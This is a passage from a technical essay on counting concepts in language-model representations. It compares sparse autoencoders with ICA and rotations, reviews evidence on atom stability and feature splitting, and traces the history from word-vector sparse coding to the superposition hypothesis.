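| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version can still learn a good deal, so its results are less damning than they look. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, whereas random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn without constraint, and the readability test depends only on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines.

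The frozen encoder is the more informative control. Its reading directions were random, yet about 30 per cent of its atoms scored above 0.7. That is roughly 22,000 atoms, or nearly ten for every dimension, and a larger dictionary would presumably contain more. A similar problem affects sparse probing, which tests whether a single atom can predict a property such as the sentiment of a review. With 225 active atoms on average, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of atoms, some will align with any given concept by chance.

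They conclude that these tests cannot establish that an autoencoder has found the model's features, and say explicitly that they are not judging sparse autoencoders in general. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes a related claim in its title, for the case where the language model itself is random.

### When the right answer is known

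The same researchers also built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave every autoencoder the correct number of atoms and sparsity. When the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When the features ranged from very rare to common, as they probably do in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

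Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder still, because real features are correlated and theirs are independent. But their test is harder than the real case in one respect, because it has fewer dimensions relative to the number that sparse optimisation needs. With the constants in the earlier formulas set to 1, sparse optimisation needs about 100 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, and the test has 100. For 160 active features out of 73,728, it needs about 980, and Gemma has 2,304. So I would not assume that the 7 to 9 per cent applies to language models. As in SynthSAEBench, though, good reconstruction did not mean that the atoms were right, even when the autoencoders had the correct number of atoms.

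### Do the same atoms come back?

For word vectors, recurrence across training runs was better evidence for an atom than readability. About two-thirds of Arora's atoms recurred. Autoencoders for language models have a reputation for learning different features from run to run. Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reports this problem in runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting values.

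Some of this instability may come from a single dominant direction in the activations. In several layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, one direction accounts for almost all the variance, so an autoencoder can greatly reduce its error by concentrating on that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests what happens when the dictionary no longer has to reconstruct it.

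| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Variance along the top direction | Top 50 features shared across seeds | Same, with that direction bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93–94% | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 93–94% | 8% | 92% |
| 23 (final) | 11% | 96% | no improvement |

The effect was even larger for crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two sets of activations. Sharing rose from 3–4 per cent to 83–93 per cent, and bypassing a random direction gave no comparable gain. Different seeds can therefore produce different features even where a more stable set exists. But fifty features are far fewer than the model's dimensions, so we can't tell from this result whether the stable set is larger than a rotation could provide.

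Changing the size of the dictionary causes another kind of instability, called feature splitting. A small autoencoder may have one atom for San Francisco, while a larger one has separate atoms for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. The added detail is harmless in itself, since these are different places, but the general atom may disappear when the specific ones are added. If every increase in M replaced the old atoms with finer ones, the number of concepts counted would depend entirely on the largest M the researcher tried.

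### A theory in which the atoms are fixed

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what would follow if a model did have a fixed set of atoms. (The same three researchers proved the bounds on linear readouts.) They assume that every vector x the model produces is exactly Az, where the columns of A are M atoms and at most s of the weights in z are positive, with the rest zero. Two further conditions make the theorem work:

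- A weighted sum of up to 2s atoms is never much shorter than it would be if the atoms were perpendicular. This lets the weights be recovered from x.
- For every group of s atoms, there are inputs that use exactly that group, with weights so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

The classical uniqueness results compare dictionaries with the same M and the same s. The new theorem also covers dictionaries of other sizes. Suppose another dictionary is well behaved in the first sense and describes every vector exactly. Then it must use at least s active atoms on some vector, and at least 2s if it has fewer than M atoms in total. Otherwise, by the theorem, it would be the original dictionary in a different order, which is impossible because the original has M atoms and needs s of them for some vectors.

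The proof connects each original atom to the atoms in the rival dictionary that reconstruct it. If the rival dictionary uses fewer than 2s atoms at a time, a theorem about matchings guarantees that every original atom can be paired with a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary has at least M atoms.

Combining concepts doesn't save anything. For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the single word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part. Their dictionary would still have two words, and describing the tree would take both of them instead of one.

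In the theorem, the number of concepts, M, is the smallest number of atoms that can describe every vector exactly with fewer than 2s active at a time. This definition does not depend on whether the atoms are readable. A rotated basis has only d atoms, but a typical vector uses all of them. Peng and colleagues also cite a stronger result: if a dictionary is smaller than M by a fixed proportion, the number of active atoms it needs is comparable to d.

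Real concepts are unlikely to satisfy the second condition. A text about John Coltrane is also about jazz, so no input activates a group that includes Coltrane but not jazz. The researchers acknowledge that for such hierarchies the atoms' directions are no longer strictly unique, because part of the parent's direction can be moved into the child's. The set of inputs that activate each atom remains fixed.

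### Which atoms a small dictionary should find

No autoencoder has exactly the right size or zero error, so the theorem can't be applied to one directly. A second result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns a dictionary with only m atoms, fewer than M. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. If the dictionary has the right sparsity and an error within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom for which

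pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The proof also needs any two atoms to appear without each other reasonably often. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

If the atom of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only like √m, so making the dictionary 100 times as large makes that number ten times as large. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

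A third theorem extends the principle to families of a parent and two children. It predicts that a parent atom lost through splitting comes back once the dictionary is large enough to have a separate atom for the parent and each child.

### Testing the theory on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 90 million texts, using two models that turn a whole text into one vector. Google's gemini-embedding-2 has 3,072 dimensions and llama-embed-nemotron-8b has 4,096. Dictionary sizes ran from 512 to 131,072 atoms, each double the last, with between 32 and 128 active atoms. They counted two atoms from different dictionaries as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, and matched each atom at most once.

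The first prediction was that atoms from small dictionaries would persist in larger ones. In one 4,096-atom dictionary per model, 72.6 per cent of the atoms for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching atoms by the texts that activate them, instead of by direction, gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Larger dictionaries also kept roughly as many broad features as smaller ones and added many narrow ones. In ordinary clustering, by contrast, all the clusters shrank as their number grew.

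The researchers next tested whether the dictionaries were stable across training data. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on the full collection and on four parts of it, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the atoms matched across pairs of dictionaries. At most 15 per cent of the principal axes, which give a basis of d directions, matched, with a median of 1 per cent. PCA is a weak baseline here because principal axes depend on how often each topic occurs in the data. ICA would have been a stronger baseline, since its axes matched well across languages in word vectors.

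The test for hierarchies used known categories such as places, species and the first letters of words. At every level, recovery was best on average with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. In the first-letter categories, a lost parent returned, as predicted. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activate the Gemini atom for words starting with "a".

| Atoms in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
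|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 atoms, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of these words in place of the general "a" atom. Each combined the direction for its own two letters with some of the general "a" direction, so one fewer atom had to be active. With 131,072 atoms, the general atom again covered nearly all the words, and the specific atoms remained. The dip in the general atom's coverage disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active atoms as the largest, so this splitting may have come more from setting s too low than from having too few atoms.

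These results contradict the claim that splitting goes on forever, at least for the features tested. They don't refute the seed studies, which examined activations inside a language model. These results concern an embedding model's output, which has to summarise a whole text in a form that other programs can compare. Peng and colleagues say the natural next step is to test activations inside the model.

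### One feature that needs many atoms

An atom can be stable and readable without being a feature of its own. Engels and colleagues looked for features that occupy several dimensions and can't be broken into simpler parts. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude could be an example of the first kind, and the breed of a dog of the second. A feature whose values form a circle can't be split in either way, so it is irreducible.

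They found such circles in GPT-2 for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, has circles for days and months. To find the circles, they grouped autoencoder atoms with similar directions and looked at the part of each activation that the group reconstructs.

Atom counts can mislead for the same reason that this works. Two atoms are enough to span a plane, but then nearly every point on the circle needs both. The sparsity penalty favours placing many atoms around the circle, so that one is nearly enough for any point. A larger dictionary has room for more of them, so the number of atoms depends on M and the penalty, even though the plane still has two dimensions.

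The models use these circles. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B which day comes two days after Monday, and similar questions about days and months. Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. "Very late on Monday" lay further towards Tuesday than "Monday" did, so the circle seems to represent time continuously, with the seven day names as points along it.

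Engels and colleagues found few other clear cases and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can produce curves of this kind if the weights of a few atoms are correlated, even if the atoms' directions are unrelated. Small sets of their atoms do trace out dates and colours. Both descriptions can fit the same points, but they give different totals because one counts the circle as a single feature and the other counts the atoms around it.

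### A proper test for a basis of d axes

Rotations have had less attention in this field. Liu and Han say that ICA is rarely used to examine language models layer by layer. In a recent study, they applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations from each layer.

The standard ICA procedure often fails on these activations because a few activations are extremely large and a few axes never stabilise. Liu and Han scaled every activation to length 1 and accepted a result once 95 per cent of the axes had stabilised. If that failed, they tried again with half as many axes. In GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure worked for 2 of the 12 layers and their version worked for 10. Many layers in the three models yielded a full set of d axes.

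To see whether the axes were readable, expert annotators examined 50 drawn at random from each model. They proposed a label for the dominant end of each axis, then wrote new sentences that should or should not activate it. One GPT-2 axis, for example, responded to advice about when to attack in a video game, but not to a sentence about a dinner with the same structure. The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 axes, 127 of them with high confidence. Each label applied to only one end of an axis, and the other end could have a different label.

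Liu and Han then compared ICA with published sparse autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. ICA predicted concepts from a few coordinates about as well as the autoencoders did, and better than PCA. It was better than the autoencoders at removing one concept without affecting other concepts by changing a small or moderate number of coordinates. Many ICA axes resembled autoencoder atoms, although each method found directions that the other represented poorly.

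ICA's poor results in earlier work were probably due in part to the software. A basis of d axes can give labels about as useful as a dictionary many times its size. Liu and Han present ICA as a first look that takes little compute, and still recommend autoencoders for finer detail.

Their study also suggests that the usual readability scores are biased toward narrow axes. They measured how many preceding tokens an axis needs before it responds. The axes whose coordinates are least like a bell curve, the property that ICA looks for, tended to need the fewest, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. An axis that responds to one word or phrase is easier to label from a few examples than one that responds to the topic of a whole document. A method can therefore score well because its labels are narrow, which favors large dictionaries and has little to do with how many concepts the model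 represents.

### How many labels survive?

If readability and dictionary size are both poor guides to the number of concepts, the best available count is the number of atoms that reappear when conditions change. The table converts the percentages above into numbers of labels and compares them with d.

| What is counted | Labels | d | Labels per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable atoms with random reading directions, Gemma | about 22,000 | 2,304 | 9.6 |
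| ICA axes with a confident label, Gemma | at most about 1,980 | 2,304 | 0.86 |
| Atoms of the 4,096-atom dictionary found in all larger ones, Gemini | 2,974 | 3,072 | 0.97 |
| Same, Nemotron | 2,843 | 4,096 | 0.69 |
| Atoms shared across training data, 16,384-atom dictionaries | 4,260 to 9,670 | 3,072 or 4,096 | above 1 |
| Features matched between Gemini and Nemotron | about 11,000 | 3,072 and 4,096 | 3.6 and 2.7 |

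The first row shows that the measure can mislead, since the labels in that row are weak evidence of what Gemma has learned. In the best-known result from Peng and colleagues, about 70 per cent of the atoms persist, which is no more than the limit for a rotation. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms is too small to show that the limit can be exceeded.

Among the larger dictionaries, even those from the least similar pair of training sets share about 4,260 atoms, slightly more than either model has dimensions. Duplicates explain little of this overlap, because a stricter rule that discards any atom with more than one possible partner lowers the shared proportion only from 26–59 to 25–57 per cent.

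The last row is the strongest evidence. It counts pairs of features, one from Gemini's 131,072-atom dictionary and one from Nemotron's, whose weights have a correlation of at least 0.7 across texts. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the number to about 27,000. Similar random starting directions might partly explain agreement between dictionaries for the same model, but they can't explain agreement between these two, because their atoms lie in spaces with different numbers of dimensions. The matched features include specific ones such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and the plant genus Astragalus.

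I think this is enough evidence that a sparse code can name more concepts than any single rotation can, since it provides several times d labels that match across two different models. But the 11,000 matched features are only about 8 per cent of the atoms in each dictionary. The others may be rare concepts that neither dictionary has learned well, or arbitrary, and nobody yet knows the proportion of each.

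The matches also do not show that either model stores 11,000 independent features. Two models could match on the names of Prieto's 1,000 cities because both contain the same two-coordinate map, and they could match on many atoms around the same circle. To count features instead of names, researchers would have to group the matched atoms, test whether each group reduces to simpler parts, and check how freely those parts combine.

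## The historical record: what the word-vector studies anticipated and what they lacked

The sparse autoencoders behind these counts closely resemble the method that Faruqui and colleagues applied to word vectors in 2015, and Arora and colleagues were already writing about superposition in 2016. Saying that the word-vector studies foreshadowed the superposition hypothesis could mean that the idea appeared in them first, that they used the same method, or that they influenced later researchers, and each claim needs separate evidence.

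### What "superposition" meant in 2016

Arora and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 14 January 2016. In the abstract, they write that the senses of a word "reside in linear superposition" within its vector and that simple sparse coding can recover them. The same sentence appears in a copy on Columbia University's website, which is apparently early because it dates a companion paper to 2015. *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared more than six years later, in September 2022.

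The shared word "superposition" doesn't by itself show a shared idea, because it has two meanings. In mathematics and physics, a linear superposition is a weighted sum, which doesn't require more features than dimensions. In the toy plane, "ambassador" is a linear superposition of country and office, two directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that there are more features than dimensions, which excludes this example because it has two of each.

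The experiments anticipated sparse overcomplete codes more closely than the wording did. Arora and colleagues had a method for recovering more directions than there are dimensions. They used it to fit 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, with at most five active for each word. They also tested the weighted-sum claim on real ambiguous words by building a vector for each sense from its dictionary definition and example sentences. The cosine of the angle between a word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76 for three kinds of word vectors.

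Elhage and colleagues call this work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of, and they write that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea".

### Nobody wrote down the limit

Rotating a d-dimensional space gives at most d axes. This limit follows from elementary linear algebra, but none of the four word-vector papers closest to the question (Faruqui's, Arora's, Park's and Templeton's) states it.

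Faruqui and colleagues define an overcomplete code as one with more entries than the original vector. They object that word vectors look nothing like the theories of linguists, who sort words into discrete classes. They wanted long vectors made mostly of zeros because these resemble lists of yes-or-no properties. They don't argue that 300 axes are too few.

Park and colleagues count it as an advantage that rotation adds no dimensions and so does not make the model more complex. They report that the rotated vectors perform nearly as well as sparse ones ten times as long. This is a reasonable argument for someone who wants to feed the vectors to a classifier. They also compared rotated and raw vectors in 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions, and rotation improved the distance ratio at every size. This experiment varied the limit on the number of axes, but they reported only the average ratio, which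 can't show whether more dimensions produced more nameable concepts.

Of the word-vector studies, Templeton's comes closest to stating the limit on rotations. He notes that his atoms outnumber the dimensions and are not linearly independent, so they do not form a basis in the traditional sense. The limit follows from the same algebra, but he uses it to clarify a term and doesn't say that a rotation would have too few axes for all the atoms.

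Elhage and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that a linear representation can store only as many features as it has dimensions. The earlier researchers didn't mention this limit, I think probably because it didn't matter to them. They were trying to make vectors readable and useful, and neither goal requires counting the concepts a vector space contains. They may instead have found the limit too obvious to mention.

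### The two objectives, term by term

The table sets the objective of Faruqui and colleagues beside the loss of a basic sparse autoencoder.

| Part | Faruqui and colleagues | Basic sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error, with a fixed offset in the rebuilt vector |
| Sparsity | λ times the total size of the weights | The same |
| Sign of the weights | Either; one variant forbids negative weights | Never negative, because of the ReLU |
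| Length of the atoms | A small penalty, tuned to keep it near 1 | Usually held at 1 |
| Atoms per dimension | 10 or 20 | Typically 16 to 64 |
| Source of the weights | A separate search for each word | One learned formula for all inputs |

Apart from the last row, the differences are small. (Faruqui's printed formula for the non-negative variant also forbids negative entries in the atoms, but the text applies the rule only to the weights.)

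Even the last row hides a resemblance. Faruqui's program keeps a running average of the slope of the squared error with respect to each weight. If the size of this average is at most λ, the program sets the weight to zero. Otherwise it subtracts λ and multiplies the result by a step size. In the non-negative variant, it also replaces negative weights with zero. Suppose that the search starts with every weight at zero. The slope for an atom a is then −2a · x, so the first step sets its weight to

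(step size) × ReLU(2a · x − λ).

Apart from the step size, this is the encoder formula of a sparse autoencoder, with 2a as the reading direction and −λ as the constant.

The encoder stops there, but Faruqui's search goes on to subtract the current reconstruction from x and compare the atoms with what is left, repeating this at each later step. This removes false signals from overlapping atoms. For example, a word purely about diplomacy lies at (0.45, 0.89) in the toy plane. With λ = 0.5 and a step size of 1, the formula gives diplomacy a weight of 1.5 and country a weight of 0.4, although the word has nothing to do with country. The weights that minimize the search's objective are 0.75 for diplomacy and zero for country. Training can give an autoencoder better reading directions and thresholds than these, but it still has to compute the weights for every combination of atoms in one step.

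Searching separately for each word's code is practical when the vocabulary is fixed. For 100,000 words and 3,000 atoms, Faruqui's program would adjust 300 million weights. An encoder for the same 300-dimensional vectors needs about 900,000 parameters, however many words there are, and can encode a new vector without another search. That ability matters much more for language models, where nearly every activation is new.

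SPINE, introduced by Subramanian and colleagues in 2017, had a learned encoder for word vectors, though its sparsity penalties differed from those of the later autoencoders. By then researchers had used every main part of those autoencoders on word vectors: an overcomplete dictionary, a penalty on total weight, non-negative weights and a one-step encoder.

### Who cited whom

The shared mathematics comes from neuroscience. In *Sparse Coding with an Overcomplete Basis Set* (1997), Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the brain's first visual area represents images with a few active units from an overcomplete set. Faruqui and colleagues cite them for the term "overcomplete". Arora and colleagues treat sparse coding as a standard tool, and cite the 2012 paper by Murphy and colleagues that introduced NNSE as an earlier use of it on words. Faruqui and colleagues had also followed that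 paper in designing their intrusion test. Elhage and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues in their work on toy models.

Elhage and colleagues write that Gabriel Goh extended Arora's atoms to other kinds of embedding vectors, and they thank him for detailed feedback on their paper.

This work led to the autoencoders of 2023. Elhage and colleagues suggested finding an overcomplete set of directions in a trained network's activations, which they described as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this and reported their results in a comment published with the paper. On synthetic data, a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on total weight learned features almost identical to the true ones. They also tried to estimate the number of features by counting atoms that never became active, by watching the loss, and by comparing autoencoders of different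 sizes. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or needed more training. Sharkey later co-wrote the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and Chris Olah co-wrote both *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*.

A second connection is Olshausen himself, who wrote the 2019 paper on word factors with Zhang, Yubei Chen and others. He and Chen then worked with Yun and colleagues on the 2021 paper that extended the approach to BERT, whose vectors its title describes as "a linear superposition of transformer factors". This is the clearest case of people carrying the method from one field to the next. They took it from the visual cortex to word vectors and then to a transformer, without going through the toy models.

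A third possible connection, a shared author, is unproven. Adly Templeton wrote *Word Equations* at Williams College, and Anthropic's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders has a lead author with the same name. The name is uncommon, and *Word Equations* ends with the hope of learning how such methods apply to deep learning models. This suggests that they may be the same person but doesn't establish it, so I give the connection no weight.

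### What the earlier studies lacked

Faruqui and colleagues imposed sparsity on a code to make it easier to read and faster to compute with. Elhage and colleagues treat sparsity as a fact about the world that lets a network tolerate overlapping directions. They mention people with a modest public presence, whom a language model may have learned about even though they come up less than once in a million tokens. This reasoning explains why a network would store features in overlapping directions, which the earlier method for rewriting vectors did not.

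The explanation depends on interference, which the word-vector studies barely discussed. Arora and colleagues came closest when they explained why they allowed only five atoms for each word. The atoms in a word's code tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of their weights add up to roughly the squared length of the vector. As a word uses more atoms, some of the weights must shrink until they are indistinguishable from noise. For a vector of length 1, five equal weights would each be 0.45, and 25 would each be 0.2. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, the best match to a given vector also has a dot product of about 0.2, so an even spread over 25 atoms would be hard to tell from chance.

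This argument limits the number of atoms that a researcher can identify in one word. It says nothing about what overlap costs the program that uses the vector, or about how many atoms the space can hold. Elhage and colleagues connect the second question to compressed sensing. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, then storing more features also means having more of them active at once. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the dimension, up to a constant times

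d / (p log(1/p)).

With natural logarithms and the constant set to 1, the formula allows about 4 features per dimension at p = 0.1 and about 145 at p = 0.001. The actual constant is unknown, but the formula shows that more features fit when they are rarer.

The word-vector studies also never showed that a network used the atoms. Arora and colleagues claimed more than readability, since in their model the atoms correspond to the topics that generate text, but that claim is about the text rather than a network's computation. Templeton trained simple classifiers on his sparse codes. In the one for film reviews, the largest coefficients were −157 for "dreadful", −153 for "horrible" and +150 for "fabulous", so it is easy to see what the classifier relies on. In another classifier, the atom "wonder" had a coefficient of −77 for questions whose answer is a person. The atom turned out to represent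 words like "how" and "why" but not "who", which Templeton thinks is probably noise. These results show that a new model can learn from the atoms, but not that a model trained on the original vectors would use the same ones.

In the toy networks, by contrast, the experimenters supplied the features, so they know that the features stored in superposition are the ones the network uses. Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute the absolute values of these features, which shows that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

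The best test of a feature in a language model is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. In the word-vector studies, Rothe and Schütze flipped a word's sentiment coordinate to look for its antonym, and Park and colleagues proposed removing the axes that a task doesn't need, mainly to save storage and simplify the models that use the vectors. But nobody in the word-vector studies edited a feature inside a working network to find out what it did.

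Neel Nanda describes a test of this kind in another comment on the toy-model paper. Other researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small network could read the state of the board from the transformer's activations, but a linear readout could not, which seemed to count against the idea that features are directions. Nanda found that a linear readout does work if it labels each piece as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. When he changed the activations along these directions, the model played moves that were legal on the edited board. This is evidence that the model uses the directions, although it doesn't show that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

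### Descent or common ancestry?

One could object that the word-vector studies and the later work both developed from sparse coding, largely independently of each other. Their near-identical objectives fit this view well. Elhage and colleagues cite Olshausen's early work, along with a textbook on sparse coding and k-SVD, the algorithm that Arora and colleagues used. Anyone who started from these sources could have written nearly the same loss without knowing Faruqui's work.

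Elhage and colleagues also describe a separate origin for the superposition hypothesis. While some researchers studied word embeddings, others tried to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. They suspected that the activity of other neurons indicates which of those things is present, and this idea eventually became the hypothesis. Crediting Arora with the earliest reference doesn't mean that the idea came from him. Elhage and colleagues thank two people, including Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for pointing out related work that they had missed, so their history is partly a reconstruction.

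Common ancestry explains the equation better than it explains how people used it. Neuroscientists usually treat an image as the input and the brain's neurons as the sparse code. Elhage and colleagues point out that they do the reverse, taking the activity of a network's neurons as the input and looking for sparse features in it. Faruqui and Arora had already made the same reversal, with learned word vectors as the input. Others could have arrived at it independently, but Olshausen and Chen plainly did not have to, since they worked on both word vectors and BERT.

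I think "foreshadowed" is fair for Arora and colleagues, who had most of the hypothesis for word vectors but not interference or a reason for a network to represent concepts this way. The word is too weak for SPINE, which was already a sparse autoencoder. The evidence for influence is good along the route from Olshausen to BERT, but weaker for "Toy Models of Superposition", which acknowledges Arora's work without naming it as a starting point.

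The rotation studies anticipated the later argument by Elhage and colleagues that the individual axes of a word embedding mean nothing in particular. Carrington and colleagues made much the same point in 2019, and Park and colleagues set out to fix the problem in 2017. The rotation studies did not anticipate superposition, because they never looked for more than d concepts at a time.
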